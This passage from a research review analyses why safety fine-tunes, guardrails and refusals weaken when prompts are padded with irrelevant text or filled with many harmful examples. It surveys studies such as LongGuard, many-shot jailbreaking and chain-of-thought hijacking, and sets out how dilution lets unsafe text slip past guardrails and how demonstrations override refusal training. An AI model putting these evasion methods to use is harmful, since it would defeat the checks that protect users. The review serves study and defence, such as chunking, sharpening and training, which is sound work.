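
The main experiments used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001. At higher rates, the fine-tuned model could answer in German even if nothing in the cache favoured it. In most cases its cache could also still make the untuned model answer in German, so either the cache or the weights were enough to produce the behaviour. But after full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the untuned model answered in German only 21% of the time when given the cache, which means most of the behaviour had moved into the weights used during the answer.

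Refusal showed the same trend, and with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0001 it persisted in every reply. The trend was less clear for misalignment. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 and Llama gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time with their own caches and at most 2% of the time with the untuned model's caches. The capabilities stayed mainly in the weights at every learning rate tested.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A safety fine-tune of a much larger model may not depend on the same few tokens, especially if its developer trained it extensively.

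### Padding before and after the pivotal tokens

None of these cache and activation experiments compared clean prompts with padded ones, so applying their results to padding requires inference. Part of that inference follows directly from how a causal transformer works.

Suppose a fine-tuned model receives the same request in two prompts, one of which also contains a chapter of a novel. Because a token's representations depend only on that token and earlier ones, the tokens before the chapter have the same representations in both prompts at every layer. The tokens after it have different representations because the model computes them with the chapter in its context.

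| Position of the padding | Tokens with the same representations | Tokens with new representations |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | Only the template tokens before it | The rest of the system prompt, the request and the closing template tokens |
| Start of the user's turn, before the request | The system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn | The request and the closing template tokens |
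| End of the user's turn, after the request | The system prompt and the request | The closing template tokens |

Padding can change how later tokens use the earlier ones, but not what the model has stored for them. If the later tokens' queries and all other attention scores stayed the same, the earlier tokens would receive less attention, which is the dilution explanation. In a real model, the queries change and the distance to the earlier tokens grows, so attention to a particular earlier token could rise.

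Padding may change the stored representations of the tokens after it, and experiments on cache sharing suggest that the change can be considerable. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) cached a passage that followed a prompt containing a family name, then kept only the passage's part of the cache. Models could occasionally reproduce the name from it, although the name wasn't in the passage. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) cached documents separately and joined the caches, so that no document's representation reflected the others. On questions that required several documents, the joined caches gave the models only 21% of the benefit of processing the documents together. However, the context in both experiments was informative, and irrelevant padding may change the representations of later tokens less.

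A behaviour that depends on system-prompt tokens, as German partly did in Qwen2.5, should be fairly robust to padding in the user's turn. Those tokens come before the padding and are unchanged by it, so their influence could fall only if the model attends to them less or differently. Dispositions should be more vulnerable, because much of their effect comes from the closing template tokens, which always follow the padding.

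An exposed behaviour may still survive. The fine-tuned model also uses its own weights to compute the closing tokens in the padded prompt, and it may make the same change there as it did without the padding. This again depends on coverage, because in training those tokens came only after short, clean requests. The padding might even help preserve the behaviour if the fine-tuned weights produce the same shift at every token of the novel.

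Capabilities should hold up better, apart from any harm that padding also does to the untuned model. Behaviours trained at a high learning rate, which the model can produce even with an untuned cache, should also hold up better. Learned facts are probably an exception when the padding comes before the name.

The argument also needs to change for models such as Qwen3.5. In 24 of its 32 attention layers, Qwen3.5 keeps a fixed-size summary of all the text so far instead of a key and value for each token. Padding updates that summary, so even information from the system prompt can change before the model reaches the request.

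### Testing the inference

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test. It measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the untuned model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more misaligned answers. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This supports the coverage view for ordinary prompts.

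They then paraphrased the prompts or appended random tokens. Distance no longer predicted how misalignment shifted, so simple distance is a poor guide to the effect of padding. A direction in activation space, fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers on the original prompts, still predicted the shift reasonably well. Tokens appended after a request cannot change the request's representation, so any effect they had must have come through later tokens.

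A patching experiment could show how irrelevant context weakens a fine-tuned behaviour. A researcher would put unrelated prose between the system prompt and the request, choose a behaviour that the prose weakens, and use the same fine-tuned model as both source and target. To separate the possible causes, the researcher would replace the cached request and closing template tokens with their versions from the prompt without the prose and, as a second change, stop the answer from attending to the prose.

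| | Answer can attend to the prose | Answer cannot attend to the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Later prompt tokens from the padded prompt | Ordinary padded prompt | Tests the effect of changed representations |
| Later prompt tokens from the clean prompt | Tests the effect of competition for attention | Should nearly match the clean prompt |

If the clean representations restored the behaviour while the answer could still attend to the prose, changed representations would be the main cause. If blocking attention to the prose restored it, competition for attention during the answer would better explain the loss. Any loss that remained with both changes would point to the greater distance from the system prompt. The swapped tokens would need new position codes to match their place in the longer prompt, a correction that Shi and colleagues call position alignment.

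The researcher would have to run the same four tests on the untuned model to calculate the retained effect in each. Repeating the tests with a convention, a disposition and a capability, at both low and high learning rates, would show whether the tokens that carry a behaviour also determine how well it survives padding.

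## The view that padding draws attention from the relevant text

The second explanation is that padding competes with the relevant text for attention, one of the possible causes in that experiment. On this view, the intervention is intact, but the tokens that should trigger it get too little attention when padding surrounds them. A safety fine-tune would fail because the dangerous request barely affects the model's answer.

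### Dilution in the softmax

An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores, the comparisons between queries and keys, into weights:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose a prompt contains n relevant tokens and L padding tokens. Every padding token has the same score s, and every relevant token scores d higher. The relevant tokens then contribute n·e^(s+d) to the sum and the padding contributes L·e^s. The factor e^s cancels, so the relevant tokens' share of the attention is

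share = n·e^d / (n·e^d + L)

With n = 50 and d = 5, n·e^d is about 7,421. The relevant tokens get 97% of the attention when there are 250 padding tokens and 19% when there are 32,000. These percentages depend heavily on d.

| Padding tokens | Share if d = 3 | Share if d = 5 | Share if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 2,500 | 29% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 32,000 | 3% | 19% | 97% |

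A value of 5 is realistic for many heads. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. Some heads had much wider gaps, up to 14.8 and 32.7 respectively. If a head used such a gap to separate the request from the padding, 32,000 extra tokens would barely change its attention to the request. They also proved that dilution must eventually happen in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention, because its scores cannot grow without limit. The proof does not show that dilution happens at the lengths people use.

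*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that d has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the share constant. It has to rise by 0.69 each time the padding doubles. In the example, d would have to rise from 5 to about 9.9 to hold the share at 97%. Dilution is worse when there are fewer relevant tokens. With 10 instead of 50, the padding reduces the share from 86% to 4%.

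The formula describes a single head, but a model has hundreds, with different values of d. It also gives all padding the same score, so a page of random numbers counts as much as a page that resembles the request. It keeps d fixed as the padding grows, although padding can also change the queries and keys. For that reason, *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) treats dilution as only a possible cause of agents overlooking safety constraints.

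### Neutral and competing text

The assumption of equal scores matters a great deal. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked small models for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code, which are similar to the near-copies of the evidence in the earlier study of distractors.

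Attention was still a good predictor of how much probability the correct code lost. Liu measured the attention that eight selected heads paid to the true statement in about 126,000 trials on five models. The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2% to 8%. In the Qwen model, the correct code lost almost no probability until the share had fallen to about 0.35, and then the losses rose steeply. If narrow interventions have a similar threshold, they could pass a test with moderate padding and fail with a little more.

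These correlations do not show that low attention causes the errors. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* by changing the attention. They trained a small model to search a collection of documents in its prompt and pick the one that answers a question. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the correct document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. A version of the model that multiplied attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, roughly what the formula calls for, succeeded about 17% of the time. However, many of the other documents were deliberately similar to the correct one, so this too was a test of competing text.

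### LongGuard

The most direct evidence about narrow interventions comes from safety guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that labels another model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a general language model for this single task, almost entirely on short text, so most guardrails are narrow fine-tunes.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They took short prompts and replies with known labels from 17 public benchmarks and placed each one in Wikipedia text that a set of guardrails had judged harmless. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

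Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe samples that a guardrail flags, fell in all 15 cases, by an average of 50 percentage points. It dropped from 84% to 69% for the most robust guardrail and from 86% to 0.1% for the least robust, WildGuard. Recall on safe samples fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the guardrails mostly failed by calling unsafe text safe. Dilution doesn't obviously explain a second kind of failure. At the greatest length, WildGuard and one other guardrail gave no readable verdict on more than a third of the inputs, which the researchers scored as errors.

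Adding Wikipedia text lengthens the input and reduces the unsafe part's share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control that repeated the unsafe text until it filled the whole length.

| Text that fills the input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the unsafe text | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

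About a third of the fall therefore occurs even without dilution. This estimate is rough, because copies also give a guardrail many chances to notice the same problem, which could hide some of the harm from length. But detection rates closely followed the share of unsafe text. The guardrails caught 74% of unsafe prompts and 84% of unsafe replies when unsafe text made up at least half the words, compared with 32% and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%.

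The study did not score the untuned models, which don't answer in the guardrails' format, so it doesn't show how much of the tuning's effect was retained. Some of the loss may reflect a weakness that the base models already had.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined the internal workings of six of the guardrails. If dilution is the cause, less attention to the unsafe text should weaken the evidence for an "unsafe" verdict, and weaker evidence should produce more misses. They measured each step at the last token of the input, where the model computes its verdict.

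Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. Attention in the worked example falls by a factor of 5.1 over a similar range, but the match may be a coincidence because the average includes many heads with other functions. Most of the lost attention went to the Wikipedia text. The logit margin (the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe") shrank in all six models and often became negative, which changes the verdict to "safe". In the control with repeated text, attention to the unsafe text rose with length and the margin showed no general decline.

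All three quantities change with length, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part that length can predict. They used 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of eight lengths.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation after removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
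| Logit margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The links remain after the correction, but the 48 points come from only six models, and lasting differences between those models could produce part of the correlation. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with a causal chain, not as proof of one.

### Heads that fine-tuning strengthened

In each guardrail, the 5% of attention heads that attended most to the unsafe text supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. The heads that most consistently attended more to unsafe text than to padding at every length were mostly in the middle and later layers.

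Fine-tuning strengthened heads that the base models already had. When Chen and colleagues ran the same inputs through the base models, the heads ranked in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.96. At 32,768 words, however, the selected heads in the guardrails gave the unsafe text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the corresponding heads in the base models. This effect of fine-tuning therefore persisted in long inputs, as the dilution view requires, but it was no longer enough for a correct verdict.

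Two interventions tested whether restoring attention to the unsafe text restores recall on inputs of about 8,000 words or more. With all the padding visible, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe samples. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe text and the template, the guardrails caught 70.2%. This result gives the attention view only limited support, because hiding the padding nearly recreates the clean prompt, and any explanation of why padding does harm would predict a recovery.

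In the other, more informative intervention, the researchers left the padding in place and multiplied the final token's attention to the unsafe text, only in the selected heads. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. Attention in the selected heads therefore has a modest causal effect on recall. An eightfold increase should roughly offset the average loss of attention, yet it raised recall much less than removing the padding did. The rest of the loss may come from other heads, or from changes the padding had already made to the representations of tokens after the unsafe text.

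### Chunking and sharpening

Chen and colleagues based two remedies on this diagnosis, neither of which needs further training. One of them, chunking, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. Unsafe text then makes up a larger share of the piece being checked than it did of the whole input.

Sharpening divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number below one, which widens the gaps between them. In the worked example, dividing by 0.5 would raise d from 5 to 10 and the relevant text's share of attention at 32,000 padding tokens from 19% to 97%. Unlike the multiplication experiment, sharpening does not require knowing where the unsafe text is.

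The best settings varied with length, so the researchers chose them separately for each length, and separately for prompts and replies. They also kept every "unsafe" verdict that the original guardrail gave. The table shows averages for the six guardrails. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines unsafe recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| | Original guardrail | With chunking | With sharpening |
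|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on held-out samples from the main benchmark | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Average gain over five benchmarks | – | 21.8 points | 12.6 points |
| Safe samples wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Chunking works better but causes more false alarms, because each piece is another chance for a mistake. With 512 pieces of 64 words each, the guardrails flagged 75% of safe inputs. Chunking also helps only guardrails that handle long inputs poorly. Two guardrails gained about 40 points, while PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs well, gained nothing. Sharpening needs access to the model's internal attention scores, so outside users cannot apply it to a closed model.

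### The same problem in activation probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a simpler case of dilution in activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes score individual tokens and then combine the scores into one classification. The researchers tested several ways of combining the scores on short prompts and on very long ones, in which a request accompanied whole code repositories.

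| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Softmax attention within 10-token windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Softmax attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

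The first three probes were trained only on short prompts. Taking the highest-scoring window fixed most of the problem, so the model's internal vectors still contained the evidence and the softmax had averaged it away. This strongly supports dilution, though in a component with a single attention step rather than a whole language model.

Training on long prompts worked equally well, as the coverage view predicts, but it cost 22 times as much. The two explanations are compatible here, because dilution describes what goes wrong in the computation and the lack of long training prompts explains why the probe had not learned to avoid it. Success with padded training data is therefore not evidence against dilution.

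### Results that dilution does not predict

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added Wikipedia passages to harmful queries and tested five guardrails. Five passages changed a guardrail's verdict on 10.9% of queries on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage already caused most of the changes, and going from one to ten made little difference for most of the guardrails, although Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive. If dilution were the main problem, one passage should do little harm and ten should do much more. A passage of 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, so in the worked example one would leave the relevant text with 97% of the attention and ten would leave it with about 75%.

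She and her colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. When they added passages to harmless queries that guardrails tend to flag by mistake, most of the verdicts that changed went from wrong to right. If so, the passages themselves count as evidence for "safe", and one may be enough to change a verdict. Dilution could also move verdicts towards "safe" by weakening the evidence for "unsafe", but it does not explain why the first passage has the largest effect.

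The dilution view also doesn't easily explain the effects of the padding's content. In *LongGuard*, padding on the same topic as the unsafe text did slightly less damage than random padding, but it should have done more if related text competes more strongly for attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related padding keeps the model sensitive to risk, which is plausible but isn't part of the dilution view. The formula also doesn't explain why one script should matter more than another, yet Hindi filler brought back knowledge that English filler of similar length did not. A defender could assign a different score to each kind of padding, but the view could then fit any result unless someone measured those scores in advance.

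There is also evidence that length can lower accuracy even when dilution is impossible. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy on maths, question answering and coding still dropped when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens, so that models could attend only to the relevant ones. Liu disputes the method because masking leaves a large gap in the position numbers, and such gaps are rare in training. In the retrieval task, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when visible. But Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 59% to 36%, so some padding does harm that competition between passages can't easily explain.

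### From guardrails to refusals

A chat model may still refuse harmful requests at input lengths where a guardrail fails. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran a control condition that placed an explicit harmful request inside other text. Across their 15 chat models, 100% of responses were safe with no added text and 95% were safe with 64,000 tokens of it. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, but the other 14 stayed above 90%. The guardrails in *LongGuard* lost about two thirds of their recall at lengths of the same order.

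Part of the difference may lie in the tasks. A guardrail makes an error whenever it overlooks a harmful request, but a chat model that overlooks the request can't carry it out, and Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully did what the request asked. Dilution would therefore turn a refusal into harmful help only if the model still attended to the request enough to answer it but not enough to trigger the refusal. The chat models' high scores could also reflect training, since major developers train their chat models much more broadly than a typical guardrail.

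Some evidence points to dilution in chat models. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that in open reasoning models, attention to a harmful request and the internal signal for refusal both weaken as harmless reasoning grows longer. But dilution alone should steadily lower refusal rates, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding lowered them in some models and raised them in others.

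## The view that examples in the prompt outweigh the training

The third explanation is that fine-tuning sets how likely a behaviour is before the model has seen any examples, and examples in the prompt are evidence that can outweigh that starting point. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, an ability called in-context learning. For example, after thirty English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word without instructions. On this view, a safety fine-tune would fail because the conversation so far shows an assistant that doesn't refuse.

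### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose a model can respond to a request with either the behaviour it learned in fine-tuning or an older behaviour that the fine-tune suppressed. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the older one after n examples of it:

odds after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

The prior odds are the odds on a clean prompt. The likelihood ratio r is how many times more probable each example is if the older behaviour fits this conversation than if the trained behaviour does.

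Suppose each example multiplies the odds of the older behaviour by r = 1.5. If fine-tuning has reduced the prior odds of that behaviour to 1 in 10,000, then 23 examples make it more likely than not, because 1.5²³ is about 11,200. If the prior odds are 1 in 1,000,000, it takes 35 examples.

| Examples | Probability of the older behaviour, prior odds 1 to 10,000 | Probability of the older behaviour, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
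|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 23 | 53% | 1% |
| 30 | 95% | 16% |
| 35 | 99% | 59% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 92% |

The change is sudden, so a developer who tested the first model with ten examples would see almost nothing wrong. Stronger training that makes the older behaviour a hundred times less likely at the start adds only 12 to the number of examples needed to bring it back. To protect the model at any prompt length, training would have to reduce r to 1, so that the examples no longer counted as evidence.

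### The many-shot results of 2024

During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which left room for hundreds of examples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts filled with examples of an assistant doing what safety training is meant to prevent. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to do the same. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to get malign answers from all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

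The effect grew predictably. For a harmful reply with probability p, the average of −log p followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−log p = C · n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the height of the curve, α how fast it falls as examples are added, and K the level it approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that the harmful examples work through ordinary in-context learning, which developers want to keep. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples.

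Anil and colleagues then tracked the curve during safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, so a harmful reply became less likely when the prompt had few examples, but neither reduced the slope. They also trained models to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. Again the intercept rose and the slope hardly changed.

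A higher intercept still gives some protection. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α). With a slope α of 0.5, doubling C would quadruple that number. Anil and colleagues note that this might be enough protection for a model with a limited context window.

### What post-training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve from Bayes' theorem. With two possible behaviours, the probability of the next example in the pattern is

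p(n) = (ρ₁ · P₁^(cn+1) + ρ₂ · P₂^(cn+1)) / (ρ₁ · P₁^(cn) + ρ₂ · P₂^(cn))

After n examples, the odds of the first behaviour are (ρ₁/ρ₂) × (P₁/P₂)^(cn), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the two behaviours, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of such an example under each behaviour, and c measures how much the model learns from one example. This is the earlier formula with r = (P₁/P₂)^c.

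These constants have a direct interpretation, unlike those in a power law. A researcher can fit the curve before and after post-training to see whether training changed the priors or the model's knowledge of each behaviour. Arora and colleagues first did this with small transformers trained on sequences from five random processes, which they then fine-tuned to favour one process. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning changed the priors a lot and the knowledge of each process very little, and larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more of the models' knowledge and even made sequences from the favoured process less probable.

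Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them back. They conclude that the tuning changed the prior but not the model's ability to learn the behaviours from examples.

That conclusion depends on the formula being right, and the evidence for the formula is limited. Across seven instruction-tuned models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three formulas with no Bayesian basis. On the synthetic data, however, it best predicted the rest of a curve from the first 5%. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

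Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a stronger test by changing the prior separately from the evidence. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Their model of the odds is

log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples and the other letters are fitted constants. If steering changes only the prior, it should shift the curve without changing how quickly evidence builds up.

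The formula worked well for Llama 3.1 8B on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which each persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97. These results are averages over many prompts, and the formula is less informative about any single prompt.

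In this formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the worked example understates the value of strong training. If the exponent 1 − α were one half and 23 examples still overcame prior odds of 1 to 10,000, overcoming odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would take 52 examples instead of 35. The number is finite as long as each example adds some evidence.

### When the examples are harmless

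A conversation full of ordinary, helpful answers might be evidence that the assistant will comply with a harmful request, because it shows an assistant that does what users ask. It might also be evidence that the assistant will refuse, since a helpful and harmless assistant would give the same answers. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this with prompts that contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples and varying numbers of harmless ones. They fitted a curve to the replies to 1,404 harmful requests. The table shows what the curve implies for 32 harmless examples.

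| Model | Change in the odds of complying with a harmful request |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −46% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +12% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, before preference training | +38% |

The same harmless exchanges are therefore evidence for refusal in some models and for compliance in others. In Olmo, the effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which is a second sign that post-training can change both a model's priors and how it interprets examples.

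The order of the examples also matters, with recent ones evidently counting for more. With 32 examples of each kind, compliance was higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first, by about 13 points in Olmo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. The simple formula can't explain this, because multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same result.

A model can also copy the format of the examples while still refusing as it was trained to, so a refusal doesn't show that the examples had no influence. When every example answer began with "Answer:", 87% of Llama's refusals did too. Gemma almost never copied the format when it refused.

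### Training and input cleaning

Anil and colleagues found that training did not flatten the curve, but Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened it in Llama 3.1 8B with about 4,000 training examples. Some were prompts in which an assistant repeatedly misbehaved, followed by a correct final reply. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

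They also tested input cleaning, in which the company running the model removes any chat-template markers from the user's text so that examples inside it look less like the model's own earlier turns. Two other language models judged whether replies were appropriate, and the figures are averages of their judgments. The judged replies came after the largest number of examples that reliably fitted, which was 48 in most tests.

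| Test | Original model | Input cleaning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Not insulting the user | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

On the insults test, the original model's slope was −0.013. A negative slope means that more examples make an insult more likely. Input cleaning did not change the slope but made insults less likely overall. Training brought it to 0.001, which is practically flat. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope after training was still −0.011, half the slope with cleaning alone. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the unwanted replies would return on that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window in their tests.

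In Bayesian terms, the training brought the likelihood ratio close to 1 on most of the tests, so fine-tuning can change more than the prior. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the cleaned prompts in their training data. Another possible reason is that their training prompts had up to 65 examples, more than any test prompt, while Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many examples as they had trained on. If that is the reason, the coverage view explains both results. Ackerman and Panickssery's method resembles consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the clean one.

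The side effects were small. The trained model learned a harmless task from examples just as well as the original and refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20% of the time, apparently because the training had changed the model's style.

Text added to the prompt can also help. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on prompts with 205 harmful examples. Warnings placed before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while examples of refusals placed at the start cut it only to 54%. The simple formula predicts the weak result for refusals, since a few contrary examples should cancel only a few of the 205.

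Yet *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single example of a refusal, placed after the request, greatly reduced harmful replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training gives one refusal far more weight than one harmful example. The refusal's position may also matter, because recent examples carry extra weight.

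They also propose an alternative to the Bayesian account, that examples act like temporary fine-tuning. Their derivation treats each example as a small training step on that example and ignores higher-order effects. As they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16, the internal representation of the same harmful request moved steadily from the region of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. Both accounts predict that the influence of examples builds up, so the many-shot curves alone are not enough to choose between them.

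### A reasoning model that resisted 100 examples

More recent models may be harder to sway with examples in the prompt. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a conversation containing 100 exchanges in which it appeared to have given subtly harmful medical advice. This copy of the model had not been fine-tuned, and it reasoned before each answer. None of the 194 answers it then gave to new medical questions was harmful. On questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required, its answers were aligned 0.9 percentage points more often than after 100 exchanges of correct advice. Kaplan's analysis puts any change within 2.5 points in either direction.

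The harmful examples still affected the model. It reached its token limit while reasoning and left 46 of the 240 medical questions unanswered, whereas it answered all of them when the examples gave correct advice. If all 46 missing answers had been harmful, the rate of harmful answers would have been 19%.

Reasoning may also have hidden a change. Kaplan fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 medical answers, three quarters of them harmful, and detected no change in its answers to the questions about resources and influence when it reasoned first. With reasoning off, it gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan reports only results with reasoning on for the test that put examples in the prompt. That test also used only one number of harmful examples, and if the behaviour rises steeply with that number, it could be almost absent at one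 value and common at a slightly higher one.

Still, 100 examples were close to the number that had shifted the behavior of every model in the 2024 personality tests. GPT-OSS 20B also resisted up to 128 harmful examples in Dai and Patel's experiments. The full curve is needed to tell whether these models have a lower prior or learn less from each example.

### Text that carries no evidence

Of the four explanations, only the Bayesian account predicts that irrelevant padding has no effect. If a passage is equally probable whichever behaviour belongs in the conversation, its likelihood ratio is 1, so multiplying the odds by it leaves them unchanged. Adding chapters of a novel to the prompt should therefore not weaken a safety fine-tune, however many are added.

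The prediction is hard to test because real text is rarely perfectly neutral. Suppose each token of a novel favoured the older behaviour by a ratio of just 1.001. If that evidence accumulated in full, about 9,200 tokens would overcome prior odds of 1 to 10,000. A defender of this view could therefore use such small ratios to explain almost any effect of padding. To rule this out, a researcher would have to estimate the ratio independently, or compare two passages of equal length, one that should favour the older behaviour and one that should favour the fine-tuned behaviour. If both passages weakened the fine-tune, evidence could not be the whole explanation.

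The earlier experiment on Tülu 3 came close to this comparison. Examples of rejection and examples of acceptance both weakened the trained behaviour, so something besides their content also had an effect. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt length predicted safety failures better than the content of the examples, but its main runs also included an adversarial instruction.

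Padding can weaken instructions as well. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a safety instruction in the system prompt protected models less as harmless padding grew. With enough padding, models did worse with the instruction than without it. If the model simply adds up the evidence, neutral text should not cancel an instruction. Dilution explains the loss of protection better, but it should only reduce the benefit to zero, not make the instruction harmful. A defence applied to the model's activations seemed to avoid the decay, as expected if steering changes the prior and does not depend on attention to a distant instruction.

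Kaplan also tested text with almost no content. With no reasoning, the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice was aligned 23 points less often than the one trained on correct advice. When Kaplan filled the space for reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots in both models, the gap shrank to 15 points, about 65% of its original size. A repeated sentence about thinking carefully gave almost the same result.

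This is weak evidence against the Bayesian view. Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data, and only one of the four differences between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear. The dots also may not be neutral, because they appear where the model normally reasons. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so even meaningless text there could make the model answer more as it did before the harmful training.

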